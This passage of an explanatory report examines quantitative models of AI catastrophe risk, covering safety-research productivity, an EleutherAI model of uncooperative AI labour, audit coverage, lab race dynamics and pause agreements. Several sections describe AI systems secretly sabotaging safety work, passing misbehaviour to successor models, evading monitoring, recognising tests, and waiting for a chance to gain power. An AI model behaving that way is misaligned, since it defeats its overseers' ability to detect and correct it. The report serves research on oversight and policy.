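If the project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, no policy could have kept both promises, even if research were as productive as the fit implied. An assessor could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points about an untried policy.

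The ceiling's level is also partly a modelling choice. Gan sets it so that the simulated lab uses exactly 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity. With three companies, the ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each. The project's 1 percent is an average, and the project expects the maximum to be higher because the early months carry less risk. A total hazard of 0.511 spread over three companies and 18 months averages 0.95 percent a month for each company, close to the project's figure. Spread over the 30 months available with a year of delay, it averages 0.57 percent.

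Other forecasters put the risk at full speed much lower. Gan cites the group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Rerunning the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent leaves the minimum productivity at 0.57, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. A regulator might prefer to keep the same absolute ceiling, and the last column shows the results of Gan's formula for that case.

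| Risk at full speed | Gan's matching ceiling, per month | Minimum productivity with that ceiling | Minimum productivity with the ceiling kept at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The baseline risk therefore matters a great deal if society will accept only a fixed level of danger. If the risk at full speed is 10 percent, Gan's formula rules out the original ceiling only when the productivity of safety research is below about a fifth of its fitted value. Productivity above that threshold doesn't guarantee that a workable policy exists. Under the same equations, the cautious version of learn-then-replay would need about a third of the fitted productivity.

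### Measuring the productivity of safety research

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. Gan takes this as a reason for optimism, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how much the research lowers the risk.

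On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following. At Gan's fitted productivity, six weeks of safety research at the usual share would remove about 11 percent of later hazard. Moving all capability compute to safety would raise this to about 23 percent. Neither figure describes Anthropic's delay well, because smaller research projects are continuing and Gan's equation has no variable for staff, which is mostly what Anthropic moved.

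Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It will have to judge that progress from tests and security reviews, because it can't directly observe a lower chance of catastrophe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's view that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. In Gan's terms, part of this dispute is about how much protection a month of safety work provides.

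Experiments on automated alignment research, in which AI agents try to make other models safer, could supply part of the missing evidence. Researchers can repeat them with different amounts of compute and score the results on the same tests. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its work in 8 percent of tests. Agents with a certain compute budget reduce this to 4 percent, and agents with four times the budget reduce it to 2 percent. If each halving counts as an equal gain in knowledge, quadrupling the compute doubled the knowledge gained. This would support the square root in Gan's formula for y(s).

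The same experiment could establish σ only if sabotage in tests were proportional to the chance of catastrophe in real use. A model that had only learned to recognise tests would also score 2 percent. AI may also be unusually well suited to research tasks with clear scores. Designing evaluations is safety research too, and the models in METR's test did it badly. An average over easy tasks would therefore be a poor guide to the lowest plausible productivity, which a regulator would need to know to use Gan's guarantee.

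Experiments could better estimate how long safety knowledge lasts. A lab could take the methods its agents developed on an older model, apply them unchanged to a newer one and compare the reductions in sabotage. If a method cut sabotage to a quarter on the older model (two halvings) but only to a half on the newer one (one halving), half of the knowledge would have carried over. Repeating this across several generations of models would replace one of Gan's assumptions with a measurement, at least for misbehaviour that tests can detect.

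## Misbehaviour and oversight as competing quantities

In Gan's model, safety research always makes AI safer, whoever does it. But AI is doing more of the work of building and checking new AI, and some of that work could make the next systems harder to control. A 2026 model from EleutherAI represents this possibility by dividing the AI labour that goes into building future AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool. It calculates which pool grows relative to the other as people do less of the work.

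### The two pools of labour

EleutherAI measures AI labour by its effect on progress. It defines parity as the point when AI labour equals human labour, so that removing the AI would halve the speed of AI development. The model starts with AI making human developers about 20 percent faster, so AI labour is 0.2 times human labour. Human labour then stays fixed.

Uncooperative labour is work that a sufficiently good audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to pass the same behaviour on to later systems. For example, an AI might secretly do poor safety research and train its successor to do the same. The same AI can behave well on one task and badly on the next, so EleutherAI counts tasks rather than whole systems. The uncooperative share, u, is the fraction of all AI labour that is uncooperative.

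New uncooperative labour has two sources. People and cooperative AI produce some by accident, for example through a flawed training method, and EleutherAI calls this leakage. Existing uncooperative labour also reproduces itself. In simplified notation:

New uncooperative labour = (1 − f) × [k × (1 − u + h) + p × u]

Here k is the leakage rate and h is human labour divided by AI labour. Relative self-propagation, p, is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and 1 means equally well. The fraction f is the part of all misbehaviour that developers have already learned to fix. The share then moves towards the uncooperative fraction of new labour:

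u′ = γ × (new uncooperative labour ÷ all new labour − u)

γ (gamma) sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. It affects the speed of the change but not where the share settles.

At the start, u is 0.05, h is 5, k is 0.062, p is 1 and f is 0.28. Leakage contributes 0.369 to the bracket and self-propagation contributes 0.05, and fixes reduce the total from 0.419 to 0.302. New labour totals 5.92 after subtracting the work that fixes destroy, so 5.1 percent of it is uncooperative and the uncooperative share hardly changes.

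Now suppose human labour becomes negligible (h = 0) and nothing else changes. Leakage adds only 0.059, but self-propagation still adds 0.05, and the uncooperative fraction of new labour rises to 8 percent. The share therefore grows even though neither people nor AI has become more careless.

### Documented, fixed and uncovered problems

The fraction f depends on three stocks, all measured relative to AI labour: documented but unfixed problems (b), fixed problems (s), and failure modes that current monitoring would miss (e).

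Coverage = (b + s) ÷ (b + s + e)

f = s ÷ (b + s + e)

Coverage is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers can observe. The stocks change as follows:

b′ = new documentation − ρ × b − b

s′ = ρ × b − s

e′ = new uncovered failure modes − e

ρ (rho) is the rate at which developers fix documented problems. The last term in each line is dilution, because a given stock covers less as AI labour grows. With ρ at its central value of 1.27, the stocks balance when 56 percent of documented problems have fixes. Coverage starts at 50 percent, which gives the 0.28 used above.

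People and cooperative AI produce the documentation. Every increase in AI labour adds uncovered failure modes, because larger and more complex systems are harder to check. Uncooperative labour adds more through an evasion term. In the central run, a unit of uncooperative labour adds twice as much to e as a unit of cooperative labour adds to b.

### Growth in AI labour as the clock

The prime in these equations means change per unit of growth in AI labour, rather than per month. The variable σ = ln(A ÷ A₀) measures that growth, where A is AI labour and A₀ is its starting value, so each doubling of AI labour adds about 0.69 to σ.

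EleutherAI chose this clock to avoid predicting how fast AI will develop. The choice assumes that faster development speeds up every flow in the model by the same factor, so the factor cancels out. A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore pass through the same shares in the same order. The assumption fails for anything that happens at a human pace. If regulators need a year to respond to a warning, a fast takeoff leaves them fewer doublings in which to act.

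To estimate dates, EleutherAI uses a doubling time of 5 months, with a range of 3 to 7. AI labour starts 2.3 doublings below parity, so at 5 months per doubling it reaches parity in about a year. Real companies may already be closer. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the company's AI labour at 0.7 times its human labour, half a doubling short of parity.

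### The central run

In the central run, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and crosses EleutherAI's 10 percent high-risk line when AI labour is about ten times human labour. This happens 3.3 doublings after parity, which takes about 1.4 years. With doubling times of 3 and 7 months, it would take 10 and 23 months respectively. The share then rises very slowly, passing 20 percent more than five years after parity and eventually settling near 25 percent.

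Nothing special happens at parity. EleutherAI concludes that developers can't secure the future by preparing AI well for one handover, because misbehaviour and oversight continue to compete long afterwards.

Part of the rise comes from falling coverage. Solving the equations with coverage held at 50 percent shows the share settling at about 16 percent. In the full model, the growing uncooperative pool adds to the uncovered failure modes, so coverage falls to about a third and the share settles near 25 percent.

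This settling point is fragile. If half of all AI labour were uncooperative, about 49.2 percent of new labour would be uncooperative under the equations, so the uncooperative share would shrink only slightly. Raising self-propagation by 4 percent removes this shortfall, and the uncooperative pool then grows until it takes over.

| Change from the central run | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
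| Only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself | About 1.5% |
| Leakage from AI at half the estimate | Below 10% |
| Self-propagation about 30% weaker | Below 10% |
| Monitoring effort three times as high | Below 10% |
| Fix rate six times as high | Just under 10% |
| Self-propagation 3–4% stronger | Takeover |
| Fix rate below the central value | Takeover |
| Different starting share or leakage from people | Still about 25% |

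Fixing problems faster has limited value because developers can only fix what they have observed. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves the share at about 8 percent. Better monitoring raises the limit on what they can fix, so a smaller increase in monitoring is enough. EleutherAI takes the threefold figure as a rough estimate of how much more the industry should invest in safety.

EleutherAI also ran the model with seven parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of these runs. The 35 percent figure depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose and isn't a measured probability of success. In the runs where the share ended above 20 percent, it crossed that level a median of about 1.4 years after parity, much earlier than in the central run.

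### What the parameters rest on

| Parameter | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | Data, but mostly from work other than AI development |
| Coverage today | 50% | Proxy: catch rates in monitoring experiments and in cybersecurity |
| Long-run coverage | 50% | Argument: monitoring has had time to reach a balance |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | Proxy: falling scores in Anthropic's audits |
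| Leakage, k | 0.062 | Calculated from the rows above, assuming a balance today |
| Self-propagation, p | 1 | Argument |
| Evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | Argument |
| Intercepted labour that fixes destroy | 70% | Rule of thumb |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Proxies: revenue, and compute times software efficiency |
| AI labour at the start | 0.2 of human labour | Staff reports, reduced by a guess |

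The observed rate has the best evidence, although even this is uncertain. EleutherAI combined Google DeepMind's simulated coding and research tasks, in which Gemini models committed sabotage about 2 to 3 percent of the time, with OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT conversations. EleutherAI cites a fall in the deception rate OpenAI measured, from 4.8 percent for o3 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1, which came between the two. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, deception rose from 17.6 percent for GPT-5.1 to 25.6 percent for GPT-5.2, though OpenAI considers some of those failures arguably benign.

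The rate also depends on the instructions. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5's deception rate on a test about falsifying logs rose from 3.4 to 21 percent when the model was told in the prompt that only its goal mattered. Measurements on ordinary conversations avoid such artificial prompts but can be biased in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns of meaningful bias in its estimates from representative ChatGPT conversations, because replaying old conversations with the same model gave different rates from the original traffic.

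EleutherAI estimated the fix rate from how quickly misbehaviour scores fell from one model to the next, using models that Anthropic had tested with the same version of Petri, an automated audit. The scores halved about every four months. They are ratings from 1 to 10, not frequencies, so a halved score doesn't necessarily mean half as much misbehaviour. The scores could also have fallen because models recognised that they were being tested.

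Self-propagation has the weakest basis of the important parameters. EleutherAI sets it to 1 because cooperative and uncooperative AI could each copy any strategy that helps the other reproduce. But David Johnston, the model's main author, writes in a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, that almost no self-propagation is happening now. He expects it to increase but has no good evidence about how much. EleutherAI's random runs used values from 0.85 to 1.35, and a rise of 3 or 4 percent above the central value is enough for a takeover, so the central run is weak evidence for any particular outcome.

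### Observed and true misbehaviour

Developers observe only the misbehaviour that their monitoring covers:

True rate = observed rate ÷ coverage

An observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5 percent implies a true rate of 10 percent if coverage is 25 percent, and 2.8 percent if coverage is 90 percent. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the same observation fits different combinations of the two unknowns and more data of the same kind can't separate them. Similarly, if the observed rate halves, either misbehaviour or coverage may have halved.

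The error also affects leakage, since EleutherAI calculates leakage from the true rate. The last two columns below come from solving EleutherAI's equations for other levels of coverage, assuming that coverage would stay at its present level if there were no uncooperative labour and keeping the other central values unchanged.

| Coverage | True share today | Implied leakage | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
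| 25% | 10% | 0.10 | Takeover |
| 50% | 5% | 0.06 | About 25% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 0.05 | About 6% |

The same observation is thus compatible with both a safe outcome and a complete loss of control. Coverage of 25 percent is slightly below EleutherAI's range of 30 to 90 percent, but coverage of 30 percent also leads to a takeover.

EleutherAI tested how well the observed rate of misbehaviour would work as an alarm. Of the random runs in which that rate was no higher at parity than today, 60 percent ended below the 10 percent line, compared with 29 percent of the runs in which it was higher. Waiting to check until AI labour was five times human labour separated the two groups better, with 79 and 22 percent ending below the line.

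These figures imply that the reading at parity is above today's level in about four fifths of all runs, including roughly two thirds of the runs that end well. A government that acted on every rise would often act unnecessarily. A low reading doesn't prove safety either, because EleutherAI found that every good path had a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate.

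### Retrospective audits

EleutherAI's proposed remedy is to keep testing old models with new audit methods. An old model's failure modes stay the same while the methods improve, so coverage of them should rise towards 100 percent, and the measured rate should rise towards the true one.

Suppose an audit in 2026 finds misbehaviour in 2.5 percent of a model's tasks. Later audits of the same model find 4 percent, then 4.9 percent, then 5 percent. If the results level off there, the true rate was about 5 percent and the first audit's coverage was about 50 percent. Repeating this for successive models would show whether coverage at release is rising or falling, which a modeller needs to know to estimate leakage.

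Companies would have to preserve model weights, audit tools and a representative sample of the work each model did. Work that involved searching the web is difficult to preserve because the pages change. The estimates also arrive late. EleutherAI suggests developers could allow for the delay by using older, better-understood models to build new AI. This resembles one of the AI Futures Project's options for pacing.

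EleutherAI checked one prediction against Anthropic's model cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Later cards use newer versions of Petri and tend to report a worse misbehaviour score for the same model, as predicted. The scores had not begun to level off, so they don't yet show any model's true rate of misbehaviour. Johnston notes in the companion post that the data covered only the 4.5 to 4.8 series of Claude models, which may be too short a period.

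This is fairly weak support for the model, because stricter grading would have the same effect, and Anthropic changed the AI judge with each card. A reader of the companion post argued that a rising count means little unless the rate of false alarms stays fixed. If a new audit wrongly flagged 2 percent of innocent tasks, it would add almost two percentage points to the measured rate. Human reviewers could check a sample of the newly flagged tasks to see how many were real misbehaviour.

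The model's more distinctive prediction is that observed misbehaviour will begin to curve upwards if safety effort stays the same. EleutherAI expects that, at around the same time, researchers will find AI systems passing misbehaviour on to other systems, because this self-propagation causes the upward curve. Without such findings, a rise could be due to increased leakage.

### The comparison with AI 2027

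In AI 2027, misalignment appears abruptly. Agent-3 is sometimes dishonest but tries to align its successor, while Agent-4 works against its developers. EleutherAI represents this change as a jump in leakage to 0.9. The uncooperative share is about 25 percent when AI labour is ten times human labour, and nearly 100 percent by the time it is a hundred times.

Such a jump would probably be visible. Even with coverage of only 10 percent, a rise in the uncooperative share from 5 to 50 percent would raise the observed rate from 0.5 to 5 percent. Coverage falls later than misbehaviour rises, because new uncooperative labour needs time to add to the uncovered failure modes. In EleutherAI's model, as in the scenario, there would therefore be warning signs. A gradual rise to the same end point would be much harder to detect, but it would match today's observations only if coverage were as low as about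 7 percent, which EleutherAI considers implausible.

With leakage at 0.9, developers would need to make fixing and monitoring about 30 times as productive to hold the uncooperative share just above 10 percent. EleutherAI reads the rescue in AI 2027 as slowing AI progress about tenfold and increasing safety investment about tenfold. If research output rises with the square root of investment, these changes give 10 × √10, or about 32 times as much safety work per unit of AI progress. The similarity to the required 30 is uncertain, because the scenario doesn't give the starting level of safety investment and EleutherAI had to guess the increase. The rescue also depends on a breakthrough in alignment, which the model has no variable for.

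### Limitations

EleutherAI's model holds leakage, self-propagation and the fix rate constant, although each would probably change as AI improves. EleutherAI thinks its model changes leakage too little and that AI 2027 changes it too much. More capable AI may pursue broader goals, which conflict with safety rules more often and could raise leakage. Better research could make fixes work on more kinds of misbehaviour.

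Random variation alone makes the results worse. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate moderately, the share of runs that stayed below 10 percent fell from 35 percent to 25–29 percent. With stronger fluctuations, it fell to 20–27 percent.

The model also treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating. EleutherAI knows this isn't true today and uses it as a crude allowance for the future. If it stays untrue, the central run greatly exaggerates the danger, as the 1.5 percent result in the table of changes indicates. The model could also understate the danger, because using a single average for self-propagation leaves out the possibility that the most persistent kinds of misbehaviour spread fastest and come to dominate the pool.

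In the model, fixes never affect cooperative labour by mistake. The equations therefore leave out a major drawback of stricter monitoring and can't be used to work out how much monitoring would be worthwhile.

EleutherAI designed the equations for a small uncooperative pool and considers them less informative above 10 percent. At higher shares, developers might move resources into safety, or uncooperative AI might attack the cooperative side directly. The settling point of 25 percent is in this less reliable range, so it is better read as "above 10 percent" than as an exact forecast.

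EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a simplified explanation of the model, argues that deceptive AI would distort measurements before it could disrupt the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. Even if that is true, developers have to estimate those rates from the same measurements, so deception could still distort their estimates.

Johnston puts little weight on the model's output as a prediction. Once developers have other reasons to believe that the uncooperative share is small, he would rather use a refined version as a warning system to help keep it small. Uncooperative AI would then have few resources for undermining the monitoring. The system would have to detect a rise in the uncooperative share early enough for developers to reverse it, but it wouldn't have to work after a loss of control. The hardest case is AI that behaves well almost all the time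 and waits for a rare opportunity to gain power, because the misbehaviour that auditors find would be a poor sample of the misbehaviour that matters.

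## Rival developers and the size of a lead

In models with several developers, each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. Modellers solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing only its own. EleutherAI's model treats AI development as one shared system, and Gan's model of safety knowledge reduces the rival to a fixed limit on delay, so neither explains why a developer would knowingly take a large risk.

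### Safety as the price of speed

An early and influential model of this kind comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ (mu) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI:

Score = c − s

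The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The score puts capability and safety on one scale, so dropping all precautions raises it as much as adding one unit of capability. When µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking. Nobody has measured capability or safety in these units.

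The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information raises the danger because teams can react to a close race only if they know where they stand. Suppose the leader is 0.1 units ahead, enmity is 1 and every team knows this. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than 0.1 below the leader's. This is worthwhile whenever the leader's safety is above 0.1, so the leader cuts its own safety to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

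Extra teams usually increase the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At a µ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

These results are better read as a warning about disclosure without an agreement than as a case against making labs disclose their progress. The teams in the model can't make agreements, and a real agreement to slow down would need disclosure so that each side could check the others. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

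### When a pause serves self-interest

The usual argument for racing is based on a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out and then criticises a version in which two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Only the order of these numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the order is wrong, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit and winning may not let a country dominate the others.

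To find out how bad a catastrophe must be to change the order, a modeller needs more than a ranking. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, a contest function gives the leader's chance of winning:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ (delta) is the leader's advantage in capability, and σ (sigma) measures uncertainty about the outcome. With a lead of one σ, e^(−1) is 0.368, so P is 1 ÷ 1.368, or about 73 percent. P is 50 percent with no lead and 88 percent with a lead of two σ.

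A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so a racing state's victory brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing against a paused rival also gives a state an advantage of 0.15 units of capability, or 1.5σ in the main case, where σ is 0.1. If a leader that is 1σ ahead pauses while the other state races, the leader's chance of winning falls from 73 to 38 percent.

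Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk from racing on surveys of researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while an older survey gave a 31 percent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. None of the surveys asked about a state that chooses to race. Gan's scenario assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed. The same number also sets the speed gained by racing, so a modeller who raises the risk to 30 percent doubles the speed gain too, although there is no reason the two should rise together.

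A developer values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 1 − W, and it loses C in a catastrophe. The table applies the paper's thresholds to the case where the winner takes everything (W = 1).

| Lead | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| One σ | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
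| Two σ | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A moratorium can therefore serve both states' interests if they think a catastrophe would be several times as bad as a safe win would be good. In the second column of ranges, each state prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do so. A smaller prize makes a mutual pause stable at a lower severity of catastrophe. With a lead of one σ, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the required severity from 2.8 to 1.7.

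The model makes pausing look too attractive. Even when both states pause, one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The model also includes no penalty for the delay. A real moratorium might last decades without making superintelligence safe.

The value of C is also a matter of judgement. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing opinion polls, expert statements and measures such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Polls can show that concern is growing, but they can't establish whether a government's C is 1 or 5.

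### Labs that share the danger

Gan's two papers of November 2026 add rivals to the earlier model of compute, capability and safety knowledge. In the first, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets three labs choose how much compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize:

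Lab's chance of the prize = e^(−κT) ÷ the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs

T is the number of months a lab takes to complete the takeoff period, and κ (kappa) is 0.075 per month. With two labs, this is the same contest function as before, where σ is 1 ÷ 0.075, or 13.3 months. A lab would need a head start of about 13 months for a 73 percent chance of winning.

A lab that slows down loses some chance of the prize, while the other labs share the benefit of the lower hazard. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least this much cumulative hazard:

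N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Under a common rule for all the labs, the delay would be worth accepting for only 0.0025, because the rule takes in the whole hazard and doesn't change any lab's chance of the prize.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
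|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A single-developer model can show what a slowdown would achieve, but not whether a lab would choose to slow down. If only one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Safety rules without a speed limit also lose some of their effect. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing labs raise research to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed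 in September 2026, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

If all the labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's position encourages risk-taking in a close race. The two results are consistent, because sharing the findings removes the race for position. This version doesn't account for foreign rivals, who could also use the findings.

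The size of these effects is poorly grounded. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on research, which already implies a strong contest. No value of κ produces that share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, and some of the AI Futures Model's medians are shorter than that. Labs in the model also gain nothing from serving customers and lose only 3 percent a year by waiting, which helps to explain why they accept a takeoff of 69 months.

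### Why an agreement has a time limit

The second paper has a leading country and a follower. According to Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader:

Follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap

If the leader halts, the gap closes and diffusion fades, so the follower needs longer to catch up than the original lead. When own research runs at a constant speed:

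Catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is diffusion from the leader divided by the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. With a six-month lead, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, so u is about 3.9 and 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the share is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured diffusion directly, so these shares depend on judgements about the lead and the catch-up time and are less precise than they look.

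Adding a foreign rival can reverse the effect of a safety policy. In Gan's scenario, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises the combined risk from both countries from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, and the follower, which learns about safety half as fast, draws close at a dangerous level of capability. Minimum compute shares, which spread the delay more evenly, reduce the combined risk to 41 percent. That figure assumes all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff. If both must complete it, the risk is 86 percent.

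An agreement could stop capability research in both countries, but their stocks of chips would keep growing. If compute doubles every six months, a follower that cheats after 18 months has eight times as much compute as at the start. It can therefore reach the level where the leader stopped faster than it could have at the start, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter it |
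|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

In the worked example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. Inspectors can deter cheating if their probability of catching it in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. As the follower's catch-up time falls, the detection rate needed to maintain that probability rises. It reaches 0.056 detections a month in month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. Above that rate, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

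That date depends on the invented payoffs and costs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months, the limit comes in month 10.9. An agreement would be harder between two evenly matched countries. A follower six months behind but with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

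The example also uses much lower risks of catastrophe than the rest of the scenario. With the scenario's own risks, an agreement is sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Few governments would accept a 32 percent chance of detection, since cheating would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

The mechanism is more convincing than the date because it requires only that compute grows while capability stays fixed. In this model, a treaty that also froze the stock of chips would keep the catch-up time constant. This matters for the five-year pause planned in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

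### Measuring a lead

The size of the lead, which these quantitative models need as an input, is hard to observe. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months is a judgement about the gap between two countries. Other published estimates compare open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

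The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put another open model six to seven months behind on a cyber index.

Researchers usually calculate a lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 51 on one index and matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago closed models first reached 51 and doesn't predict how long an open developer will need to reach 60.

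The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If this applies to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the true lag is nearly eight months. Even within cybersecurity, the result depends on the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the open model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on tests of offensive cyber skills but remained far behind the leading American models.

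The lag between open and closed models is also a poor measure of one country's lead over another. Chinese companies may keep their best models private, American companies release open models too, and release dates don't show how long a developer used a model internally before release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, the same range as the AI Futures Project's estimate for China. The match doesn't confirm that estimate, because the two ranges describe different groups.

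None of these figures can be used directly in the race models, because the contest for a prize depends on the difference between two future arrival dates, and the agreement model depends on how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that relies on copying the leader could have a short lag today and still need a long time to catch up after the leader stopped, although theft could close the gap at once.

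A lead in months also represents a different amount of capability as progress speeds up. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag for open models was three months, or about 7 points on its index. Its newer estimate is four months, or 8 points, which is a third more in months but only a seventh more in points.

The difference could become much larger during takeoff. Suppose a follower stays six months behind Gan's full-speed lab. When the leader is at 0 on the capability index, the follower is at about −0.06, and the leader's AI makes research only 14 percent faster than the follower's AI would with the same compute. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is at 0.29, and the leader's AI makes research about five times as fast as the follower's would. A six-month lead that gives a government little advantage at the Automated Coder milestone could therefore be decisive a year and a half later.

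## Deciding from evidence that a threshold has been crossed

In most of these models, a threshold takes effect as soon as a variable reaches it. Real developers have to decide from tests, expert opinion and incident reports whether a system has reached a threshold. They usually set the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026 and published part of their evidence.

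### OpenAI and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

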